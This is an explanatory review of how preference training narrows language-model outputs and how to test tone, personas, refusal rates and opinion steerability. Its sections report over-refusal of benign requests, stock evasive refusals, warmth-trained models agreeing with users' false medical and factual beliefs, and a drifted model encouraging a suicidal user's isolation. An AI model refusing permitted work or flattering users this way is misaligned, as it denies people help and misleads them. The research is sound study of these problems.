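To see whether such lopsided odds occur in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies per prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared the model's probabilities for them. One reply was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. OPT-1.3B showed the same pattern. This is limited evidence of preference collapse in opinions, because it concerns exact texts. Xiao and colleagues point out that a long reply is usually much less likely than a short one, since a text's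 probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One reply can also be a million times more likely than another that takes the same side. A test of preference collapse in opinions would have to add up the probabilities of all the replies that take each side.

A smaller β lets the raters overrule the starting model. In the example where the model starts with A and the raters prefer B, β = 0.1 would make it write B more than 99.9% of the time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the point at which the two answers balance:

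r(B) − r(A) = β × ln( π₀(A) / π₀(B) )

In this example, the model is equally likely to write either answer at β = 0.30. It writes A 76% of the time at β = 0.4, but only 28% of the time at β = 0.25. A small simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1 tested the formula, which predicted that the model's more likely answer would change at β = 0.132. The change occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. But the balance point differs from prompt to prompt, and developers normally use one β for all prompts, so they can't rely on tuning β to keep the model giving both answers.

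If two answers earn the same reward, no value of β will change their relative odds, because there is no difference in reward for a lower β to magnify. This is normal in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where every correct solution scores 1. If the starting model uses one valid method 19 times as often as another, both may become more common as wrong solutions disappear, but the optimal model still uses them in a ratio of 19 to 1.

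### Reversing the KL term

The usual penalty averages over replies that the trained model writes. Researchers call this the *reverse* KL divergence. The *forward* version averages over replies that the starting model writes:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln( π₀(y) / π(y) )

The forward KL penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability for one of the starting model's replies approaches zero. For this reason, people often call forward KL "mass covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking", and one might expect the forward penalty to preserve variety.

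GX-Chen and colleagues show that these descriptions don't carry over to a penalty on reward. They come from a different task, fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a complicated one with several peaks. A language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks, so it could match a varied target with either version of KL. The trouble is that the target itself is often narrow. With a forward penalty, the best solution is

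π(y) = β × π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the 80/20 example with an even start and β = 0.1, this gives A 96.5% of the time and B 3.5%. At β = 0.01, B falls to about 0.4%. Answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds, exactly as they do under the usual penalty.

Reversing the KL term therefore doesn't preserve the raters' split, although 3.5% is far better than one in a million. That improvement may partly reconcile the result with *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to limit the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A different penalty can slow the collapse even if its best solution still exaggerates the majority. Xiao and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that the starting model's bias remains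 with any of the f-divergences, the broad family that includes both versions of KL.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

An open-ended request often has many answers of about equal quality. If raters judged only quality, preference training would leave the relative probabilities of these answers about the same. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters instead prefer familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better.

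They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The starting model's log probability stands in for familiarity, since the model learned what is typical from a huge amount of text. Substituting this reward into the best solution gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp( r_true(y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the starting distribution.

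Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The more typical reply in a pair tended to be rated more helpful, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with likelihoods from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with likelihoods from GLM 4.5.

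Suppose that the starting model completes "time is a …" with "river" 60% of the time and "thief" 40%, and that the two are equally good. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the share of "river" completions rises to 94%. This can happen if raters are just slightly more comfortable with the familiar metaphor, even if they don't think it is better.

This calculation probably overstates the effect on longer replies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but their formula for γ uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a reply of N tokens, the exponent would be closer to 1 + α/(Nβ). For a 200-token story at β = 0.1, that is 1.03, which would move a 60% share to 60.3%. At β = 0.001, it would be about 3.9, which would move the share to 83%. So even if the bias is real, the size of its effect on stories is uncertain.

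Matching replies on correctness also doesn't control for other kinds of quality. A typical reply may be clearer or better organised than an unusual one, so part of the measured α may reflect real differences in helpfulness. The HelpSteer test also examined ratings rather than trained models, so it can't show how much of a model's lost variety comes from this bias.

### Why more data doesn't help

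Collecting more comparisons does reduce the effect of chance. If 100 raters are drawn from an evenly divided population, they will often split about 55/45 by chance, which training at β = 0.1 turns into 88/12. With 10,000 raters, a typical chance split is 50.5/49.5, which the same β turns into only 55/45. But lowering β to 0.01 turns even this smaller split into 88/12.

More data can't remove a real majority preference or a bias that most raters share. If people prefer familiar text, a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of that preference, and a perfect reward model would learn it exactly. According to Skobelev and colleagues, more data reduces errors in variety in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the mechanisms that narrow a model in preference training persist.

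### Disagreement that should be averaged out

Developers sometimes want a model to exaggerate the majority's preference. If 80% of raters pick the right answer to 347 × 28 and 20% misread it, a good assistant should give the right answer every time, not 80% of the time. In this case, raising the raters' odds to a high power works like a majority vote that cancels individual mistakes.

Slocum and colleagues accept this point, noting that researchers attribute much of the disagreement in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to random error. In their experiments, performance was best somewhere between standard training and an exact match to the raters' shares, and they suggest noise in the data as one reason.

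The reward model can't separate error from taste, because an 80/20 split among raters produces the same difference in scores whether the minority made a mistake or likes sad endings. Developers can help distinguish the two by showing the same raters the same pairs again a few weeks later. Raters who made a careless error will often change their answer, while those who like sad endings will mostly choose them again. Developers who have already sorted their requests by which variation in answers to keep can then limit the exaggeration of the majority's preference to requests with a right answer.

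### How closely real training follows the theory

The formulas describe the end point of perfect training, and developers stop well before that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* examines how the log of the odds between two outcomes changes during training under idealised conditions. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, the log odds start at 0 and move towards 13.9. If training stops a tenth of the way there, the model's odds are 4 to 1, the same as the raters'. They are 32 to 1 a quarter of the way there and 1,024 to 1 halfway. Stopping early therefore reduces the exaggeration, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, the target of training is still biased. The log odds will also have moved further for some prompts than for others when training stops.

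Dierking and colleagues tested conditions close to the theory's by training models on questions with only two answers, each expressing one side of a cultural value. They found that in both RLHF and DPO, the favoured side became more dominant with more training steps or a weaker penalty, as the formula predicts. They write the penalty's weight as 1/β, so their β of 10 is a weight of 0.1.

Results on ordinary text are less consistent. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with standard RLHF, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased entropy from 0.92 to 1.05, which also fits the formula. But Kirk and colleagues found that a larger penalty reduced the variety of summaries, which the formula doesn't explain.

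GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments depart from the theory in both directions. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to print either 1 or 2 and gave both numbers the same reward. The best solution would keep the starting odds, but in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up printing only one number, usually 1, which was more likely from the start. This is probably because the model samples the more likely number more often, so that number receives more of the updates that raise its probability.

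Another experiment used a smaller Qwen model, trained on real chat requests with a reward model. Before training, the model averaged 4.01 distinct answers per prompt on a test of open-ended requests. It averaged 3.96 after training with one standard algorithm and 3.88 with another, differences well within the margin of error. Variety of meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and variety of wording rose. These changes are small compared with a ratio of a million to one.

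Finished assistants sometimes show odds of that size. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models that should have chosen evenly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts the gap in log odds exceeded 14, which corresponds to odds of about 1.2 million to one. Doubling the temperature to 2 would only reduce this to about 1,100 to one, which helps to explain why raising the temperature often fails to restore variety. The paper attributes the problem to post-training aimed at following instructions, but similar odds don't prove that preference training was the cause, because SFT could produce the same gap.

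The theory also takes the SFT model as its starting point, so it can't explain variety lost earlier, which was most of the loss in Olmo 3's Think line. SFT narrows a model in a different way, without anyone comparing answers. Dierking and colleagues note that if each training prompt has one fixed answer, the best solution is to give that answer with certainty.

Not every preference dataset contains a majority and a minority. For Olmo 3's DPO stage, the developers always marked the larger model's reply as the better one. If one kind of reply wins every comparison, p is 1 and the raters' odds are infinite. The best solution then gives the losing kind no probability at all, whatever the value of β. The model can still produce that kind only because training doesn't fully reach this solution.

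## Testing tone, characters and willingness to answer

If most raters prefer gentle reviews, preference training can produce a model that is gentle nearly every time. An evaluator has to test the default tone and the requested tone separately to find out whether the model can still be harsh on request.

### Default tone and tone on request

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares the default advice of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 1,280 situations with human replies that Reddit communities had favoured. A judge model sorted the replies into five styles. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of each model's replies fell into the reassuring "Healer" style, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The effective number of styles was 1.01 to 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for the humans.

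Part of this gap may arise because the models saw each situation without the name of the forum, while the human advisers knew where they were posting. On one of the forums, people ask whether they were in the wrong, which invites criticism. The comparison also included no base models, so it shows how the assistants currently behave by default, but not how much post-training changed that behaviour.

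To test tone on request, an evaluator can write a business plan with a known flaw, such as a café with twelve seats that needs 400 customers a day to break even. The model reviews the plan several times with no instruction about tone, and several times with a request for a harsh review. Raters who don't know which prompt produced each review judge its tone. They separately note whether it mentions the flaw, because a model can add insults without adding criticism. If the raters call 5% of the default reviews harsh and 90% of the requested ones, the default is narrow but the model is steerable. If the second figure is 20%, the model has trouble being harsh even when asked.

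The same design works for an angry complaint to an airline, a comic wedding speech or a sinister monologue. Raters should also judge whether the speech is funny, since a model can copy the form of a joke without amusing anyone.

Tests of characters need a rule for refusals, because refusing can be part of playing the character. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) has a judge model score replies from 0 to 3. A reply scores 0 if the model refuses as an AI assistant, 1 if it answers as an AI assistant with no trace of the character, 2 if it says it is an AI but shows some of the character's traits, and 3 if it plays the character fully. A pirate who won't say where the treasure is buried scores 3, but an evaluator who counted every refusal as a failure would wrongly fail that reply.

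### Comparing helpful-only models with models trained on both goals

If a model can't write a harsh review, raters in the helpfulness sessions may have preferred gentle replies, or the harmlessness data may have taught the model to avoid anything hostile. To find out which, a developer can train two models from the same SFT checkpoint, one on helpfulness comparisons only and the other on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The helpful-only model should get extra helpfulness comparisons so that both models train on the same total number of comparisons.

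Suppose that raters recognise the requested harshness in 80% of the SFT model's reviews, 45% of the helpful-only model's and 43% of those from the model also trained on harmlessness data. The helpfulness data then accounts for nearly all of the loss. If the figures for sinister monologues are 75%, 70% and 35%, the harmlessness data is mostly responsible. A developer who saw only the finished assistant might blame safety training for both losses.

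In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the models on helpfulness and harmlessness, not on range of tone. Crowdworkers found it far easier to get harmful replies from the helpful-only models, and the models trained on both goals were still very helpful.

The conflict was clearest in the reward models. The team trained each one on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A reward model trained on only one goal did much worse than chance on the other, probably because the two datasets reward opposite replies to the same kind of request. If someone asks for help with a bank robbery, a reward model that has learned to favour fuller answers will tend to score the robbery plan above the refusal. One trained only on harmlessness data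 will tend to favour refusals, even when the request is innocent.

Training on a mixture largely solved this, and larger reward models depended less on the exact proportions. The team also varied the weight λ on the harmlessness data:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply a different standard to each. If so, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict partly because models fail to recognise what kind of request the user has made, and the conflict should shrink as models improve.

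The assistants trained with these rewards could still become monotonous. Earlier in the project, many gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model quickly learns replies like "I can't answer that" because they already get a very good harmlessness score, and a more thoughtful reply would score little better. The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

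### From evasion to explained refusals

Bai and colleagues also traced the stock replies to having crowdworkers pick the more harmful reply. The model could learn what to avoid from this data, but it saw few examples of an excellent response to a harmful request. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead.

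*Constitutional AI* took up this aim with its written principles. The earlier assistant could also remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Bai and colleagues report that the new models were less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness. However, they had told the crowdworkers who compared the models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the scores partly reward the behaviour the new method was designed to produce. That was reasonable if evasion is a fault, but it means that the harmlessness scores partly depend on the manner of a reply.

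A model can also give partial help. If a novelist asks how a character would poison a rival, the model can describe the character's fear and the victim's trust but leave out the dose. Tests that record only "answered" or "refused" miss partial help, so a judge needs at least one category in between. The variety of explained refusals should also be tested separately, because a model may attach the same short lecture to every one.

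Later work has tried to stop safety training from damaging other abilities in the first place. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat part of the damage as interference between training stages. Each training step changes the model's parameters in some direction, and the direction that improves safety may also make the model worse at, say, reasoning. They therefore estimate, from small sets of general data, the directions that affect general ability, and remove those from each safety update:

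g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety update and the columns of U are the directions to protect. If g is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the model moves by (0, 4) instead. Applying this method to SFT followed by DPO raised the average gain over ten tests of safety and general ability from 34% to 43% for a Qwen model and from 20% to 33% for a Llama model. The tests included knowledge and following instructions, but not tone. The method protects only what the general data represents, so a developer who wants the model to keep writing harsh reviews or sinister monologues would probably have to include examples in that data.

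### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

*Over-refusal* means declining an acceptable request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent public test prompts to six models in August 2026, once each. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed. The first three tests in the table contain prompts their creators labelled benign, and the last contains harmful ones.

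| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

The older XSTest no longer separates these models, but FalseReject still does. The harmful prompts are needed because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect over-refusal score. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the most on HarmBench and on the two harder benign tests. But the trade-off isn't fixed, since Gemini 3 Flash wrote more refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol on the harmful prompts and fewer on all the benign ones.

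The table leaves out requests that a separate classifier stopped before the model could finish answering. These were mainly prompts sent to Claude Opus 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of that model's prompts, so either the classifier or the model would have refused users 23.6% of the time. On HarmBench, the classifier blocked 34.6%, which brings the combined refusal rate to 94.3%. Developers need to know whether the classifier or the model is responsible, because retraining the model won't unblock requests that the classifier stops.

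Searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is a poor substitute for judging them. Across all prompts, the phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. The search underestimated Claude Opus 5's refusal rate, giving 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

Tests like FalseReject deliberately use prompts that look dangerous, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. *HealMed* (2026) found far fewer refusals on ordinary medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. GPT-4o's rate reached 2% in Zulu, so an English-only test would have understated its overall rate. These figures count only replies that gave no substantive information, not vague or partial answers.

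Refusal rates can be very different in a field that developers consider dangerous. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested prompts about biological research, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts on the benign ones. There were only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so this is not an estimate for biology as a whole. Across all the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% and Mistral Large 3 only 0.6%. Framing also had a large effect on some models. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under one of four alternative framings, so testing only one version of each prompt can give a misleading ranking of models.

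A developer may accept many unnecessary refusals in biology to prevent a rare catastrophe, but that reason doesn't extend to a crime novel.

### The Assistant Axis

Behavioural tests show which characters a model plays, and studies of its internal activity can show how far each character is from the model's default. Lu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five instructions for playing each of 275 characters. Under each instruction, the models answered 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model discarded replies that didn't express the character. The team then averaged the activity in a middle layer of the network over each character's remaining replies to get a *role vector*, a long list of numbers.

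They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation. On a scale where the two most extreme characters are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was within 0.03 of one of them on the most important direction. It was nearer the middle on the other leading directions.

The *Assistant Axis* itself has a simpler definition:

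axis = average activity as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

This uses only characters that the model played fully. The result closely matched the main direction of variation in all three models. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lay towards the assistant's end, while "dramatic" and "subversive" lay towards the other end.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model was writing, a technique called *steering*. They chose 50 roles that the models usually play while still identifying as an AI. Moderate steering away from the assistant made the models adopt the role fully. For example, when Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it ordinarily named the laboratory that built it, but when steered it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering replaced the role with a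 stock mystical or theatrical voice, especially in Llama and Gemma.

Steering towards the assistant made the models safer when a prompt gave them a malicious role, though they seldom refused outright. In one example, Llama was playing an extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. It suggested vandalism without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with steering.

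Conversations can also move a model along the axis without steering. The team had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the default during coding and writing help but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted and failed to recognise that an isolated user was in suicidal distress, and it encouraged the user's withdrawal from the world.

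However, distance from the default only roughly predicts harmful answers. When the team assigned a role and then asked a harmful question, the correlation between distance and harmful answers was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Requests for a particular authorial voice also moved the models away from the default, so a developer who treated all such movement as a fault would penalise ordinary creative writing.

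That is a concern for the remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, *activation capping*:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity in one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. With v of length 1 and τ = 2, the formula moves activity at position 0.5 by 1.5 units towards the assistant and leaves activity already above 2 unchanged. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies to prompts with malicious roles by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

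None of these benchmarks tests fiction or role-play. The team set τ near the default assistant's typical position, so the cap pulls back any reply that is much less assistant-like than usual. In one case study, Qwen still took on its assigned role under the cap, but this doesn't show whether it could play a poet or tyrant convincingly. Lu and colleagues also studied only medium-sized open models without reasoning training, and their simulated users may behave differently from real people.

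*Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that the form of the request also matters. In the model it studied, four role-play personas kept much of the internal activity associated with the assistant, including activity linked to traits such as reassuring the user, while characters in a story did not. A test of range should therefore ask the model both to play a tyrant in conversation and to write a scene with one, since it may do better at the scene.

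### Villains and egoists

A prompted character can differ from the assistant in what it chooses as well as in how it talks. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose repeatedly between two tasks and ranked the tasks from those choices. The rankings of the default assistant and an "evil" persona were slightly negatively correlated (−0.15). So the model can act on preferences other than the assistant's usual ones, though a model that makes a villain's choices can still write villains badly.

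Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested the writing. They took scenes from existing fiction and selected 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A judge model then listed inconsistencies with the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

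S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of these ratings, Dₘ is the highest one and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A villain with two lapses, rated 4 and 2, over six turns would score 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.5.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in scores comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models already have difficulty with characters who are selfish but not outright malicious. Written reasoning didn't help. In models where reasoning is optional, portrayals of villains scored 2.57 with it and 2.59 without.

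In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a wary exchange of smiles and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, had the queen call the king an "arrogant fool" while he raged and threatened her. A test that checks only for refusals would pass this reply, even though the model replaced the queen's deceit with open hostility. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more than ordinary aggression.

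Yi and colleagues have weaker evidence for that explanation than for the pattern. They compared finished assistants, with no base or helpful-only versions, so they can't separate safety training from other causes. A schemer may be harder to write than a hero, for example, because the writer must track what the schemer wants and what everyone else believes. They point to the low ranks of Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training. But Qwen3-Max came last, and they didn't measure how much safety training any model had received.

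The results for individual traits are also mixed. Negative traits brought larger penalties on average than positive ones, which fits the explanation. Yet among villains, the average penalty was 3.74 for loyal characters and 3.51 for ambitious ones, compared with 3.39 for manipulative and 3.33 for cruel ones. The figure for loyal villains is uncertain because there were only 23 of them, but there is no obvious reason why safety training would make a model avoid loyalty. Running the same scenes on helpful-only models would be a much better test.

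### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Developers also deliberately train models to use a particular tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training for warmth affects other behaviour. They collected real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

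On plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 points). The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

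Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in one small model. Their replies were shorter, but the effect was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. Cold replies may differ from warm ones in other ways too, as the team acknowledges, but these results show that fine-tuning alone didn't cause the errors.

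Telling a model to be warm is less risky than training it to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, that instructions to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training in the two models they tested. Errors still rose by up to 14 points when the user held a false belief.

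The damage may depend on the conversations used for training. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote only the chatbots' side of each conversation. When Cheung and Yang (2026) repeated that procedure in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, two of four models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, a change Ibrahim and colleagues had not seen. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the users' side as well, making the users blunt and sceptical, and had the assistant respond with calm warmth. Models trained on these conversations stayed warm and complied with fewer harmful requests than the original models.

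Cheung and Yang's measure relied partly on signs of refusal in the text, a weakness because these can also appear in evasive replies like those assistants gave in 2022. In one of the paper's examples of a warm refusal, the model is asked about torture, says it isn't sure what the user means, and offers to help if the user explains further. The reply is friendly and harmless but explains nothing. Cheung and Yang also didn't test whether their data prevents the factual errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

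### A stable character or a wide range

The best argument for a stable character is that it helps the users most at risk. Someone in distress may talk to a model for hours, and Lu and colleagues found that such conversations can move a model away from its default character when the user most needs sound judgement. A fixed character is also easier to test because it is predictable.

But a fixed tone also causes problems. The café owner needs to hear about the twelve seats, and a novelist can't use a schemer who shouts. Yi and colleagues add that a model that can't portray selfish or deceitful people is less useful in education and social science. Constant reassurance is also unsafe if warmth makes a model more likely to agree with false medical beliefs.

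Anthropic's aim of fixed values and a variable voice is attractive, but a developer shouldn't assume that it works, because the warmth experiments show that tone and accuracy can change together. One test is to have the model answer the same factual questions, including some that state a mistaken belief, in its default voice and in blunt, comic and sinister voices. A model playing a villain may lie to another character, but if the user steps outside the story to ask about a medicine, the answer should be as accurate as the default assistant's. Bluntness may not reduce accuracy, since most of the cold-trained models were at least about as accurate as the originals.

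## Testing which opinions the model gives and can give on request

A model that plays characters well may still take the same side on every political question. As with tone, an evaluator should test the default and the response to instructions separately. To test the default, the evaluator asks a neutral question such as "Should voting be compulsory?" The developer has to choose a standard for the answers, such as covering every reasonable view or matching the spread of views in a population. To test the response to instructions, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism, the evaluator tells the model to answer from a stated view.

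The steering test has to include instructions to take each side. A model that always opposes compulsory voting will seem to follow every instruction to oppose it, so only the instruction to support it shows whether the model can change its answer.

### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned American opinion polls into a default test called OpinionQA. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The team gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They then compared the model's answers with a group's:

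alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one set of answers into the other, with neighbouring answers one step apart. The final score is the average over all questions, and a perfect match scores 1.

Suppose a poll asks how serious a problem is, and 50% of people say "very", 30% "fairly", 15% "not very" and 5% "not at all". A model that always says "very" has a W of 0.75 and an alignment of 0.75. A model that always says "fairly" gets the same scores, as does one that gives all four answers equal probability. An evaluator therefore can't use the alignment score alone to distinguish a model with one fixed opinion from one that guesses, and should also report the effective number of answers.

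These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI, base) | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, human feedback) | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

text-davinci-003 matched liberals better than conservatives, while davinci matched both about equally. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from all three groups, so a shift to the left explains only part of the change. The rest comes from concentration. text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, and its approval of Joe Biden was about 99%, which is higher than among actual Democrats. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers towards its most common one, text-davinci-003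 fitted the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Preference training that exaggerates the majority's lead would produce this pattern.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI didn't build text-davinci-003 directly on davinci, and AI21's human-feedback model stayed close to its base models. The small model ada scored highest of the nine for every ideological and income group, but this may be because it spread its guesses widely rather than because it represented Americans well.

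To test steering, Santurkar and colleagues used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. They told the model about the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Even when they counted only the best of the three methods for each question, the improvement was modest. Most models moved closer to all the groups by a similar amount, so the groups a model had represented worst usually remained the worst represented.

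Dierking and colleagues found a similar problem in a newer model, using more recent Pew data. They selected questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans. Before any extra training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions, and it could give both groups' answers on request for only 46% of these questions. On questions that divide atheists from Protestants, it gave each group's answer about equally often by default, but it could give both on request only 42% of the time.

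### Training a model towards one side

Surveys of finished models can't show whether training reduced their steerability. Dierking and colleagues tested this directly by training models to favour one side of a disagreement and measuring both default and steerability along the way. Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable options each. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work on cultural differences:

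| Dimension | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question authority | Defer to leaders |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Stay flexible | Seek structure |
| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and success |
| Time orientation | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Favour future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restrain enjoyment | Enjoy life freely |

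The team used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They used SFT to train twelve copies of each model, one towards each side of each dimension. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama with RLHF. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

The default prompt was an instruction to answer from the perspective the model would normally take. The steering prompt contained a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and an instruction to follow it without exception. Each question appeared with its two options in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the option listed first. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose correctly for both sides.

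SFT changed the default very quickly. By the end, Llama chose the trained side on almost every held-out question, including 99% of those about work and family. The share of steerable questions fell from 88% to 0.9%. It was about 1% on work and family, so the loss extended to topics that were not in the training data. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma showed the same pattern.

The DPO results show most clearly that a narrow default need not reduce steerability. With GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% when the penalty weight β was 2 and fell below 25% when β was 0.05. A developer who measured only the default would have seen little difference between these two models.

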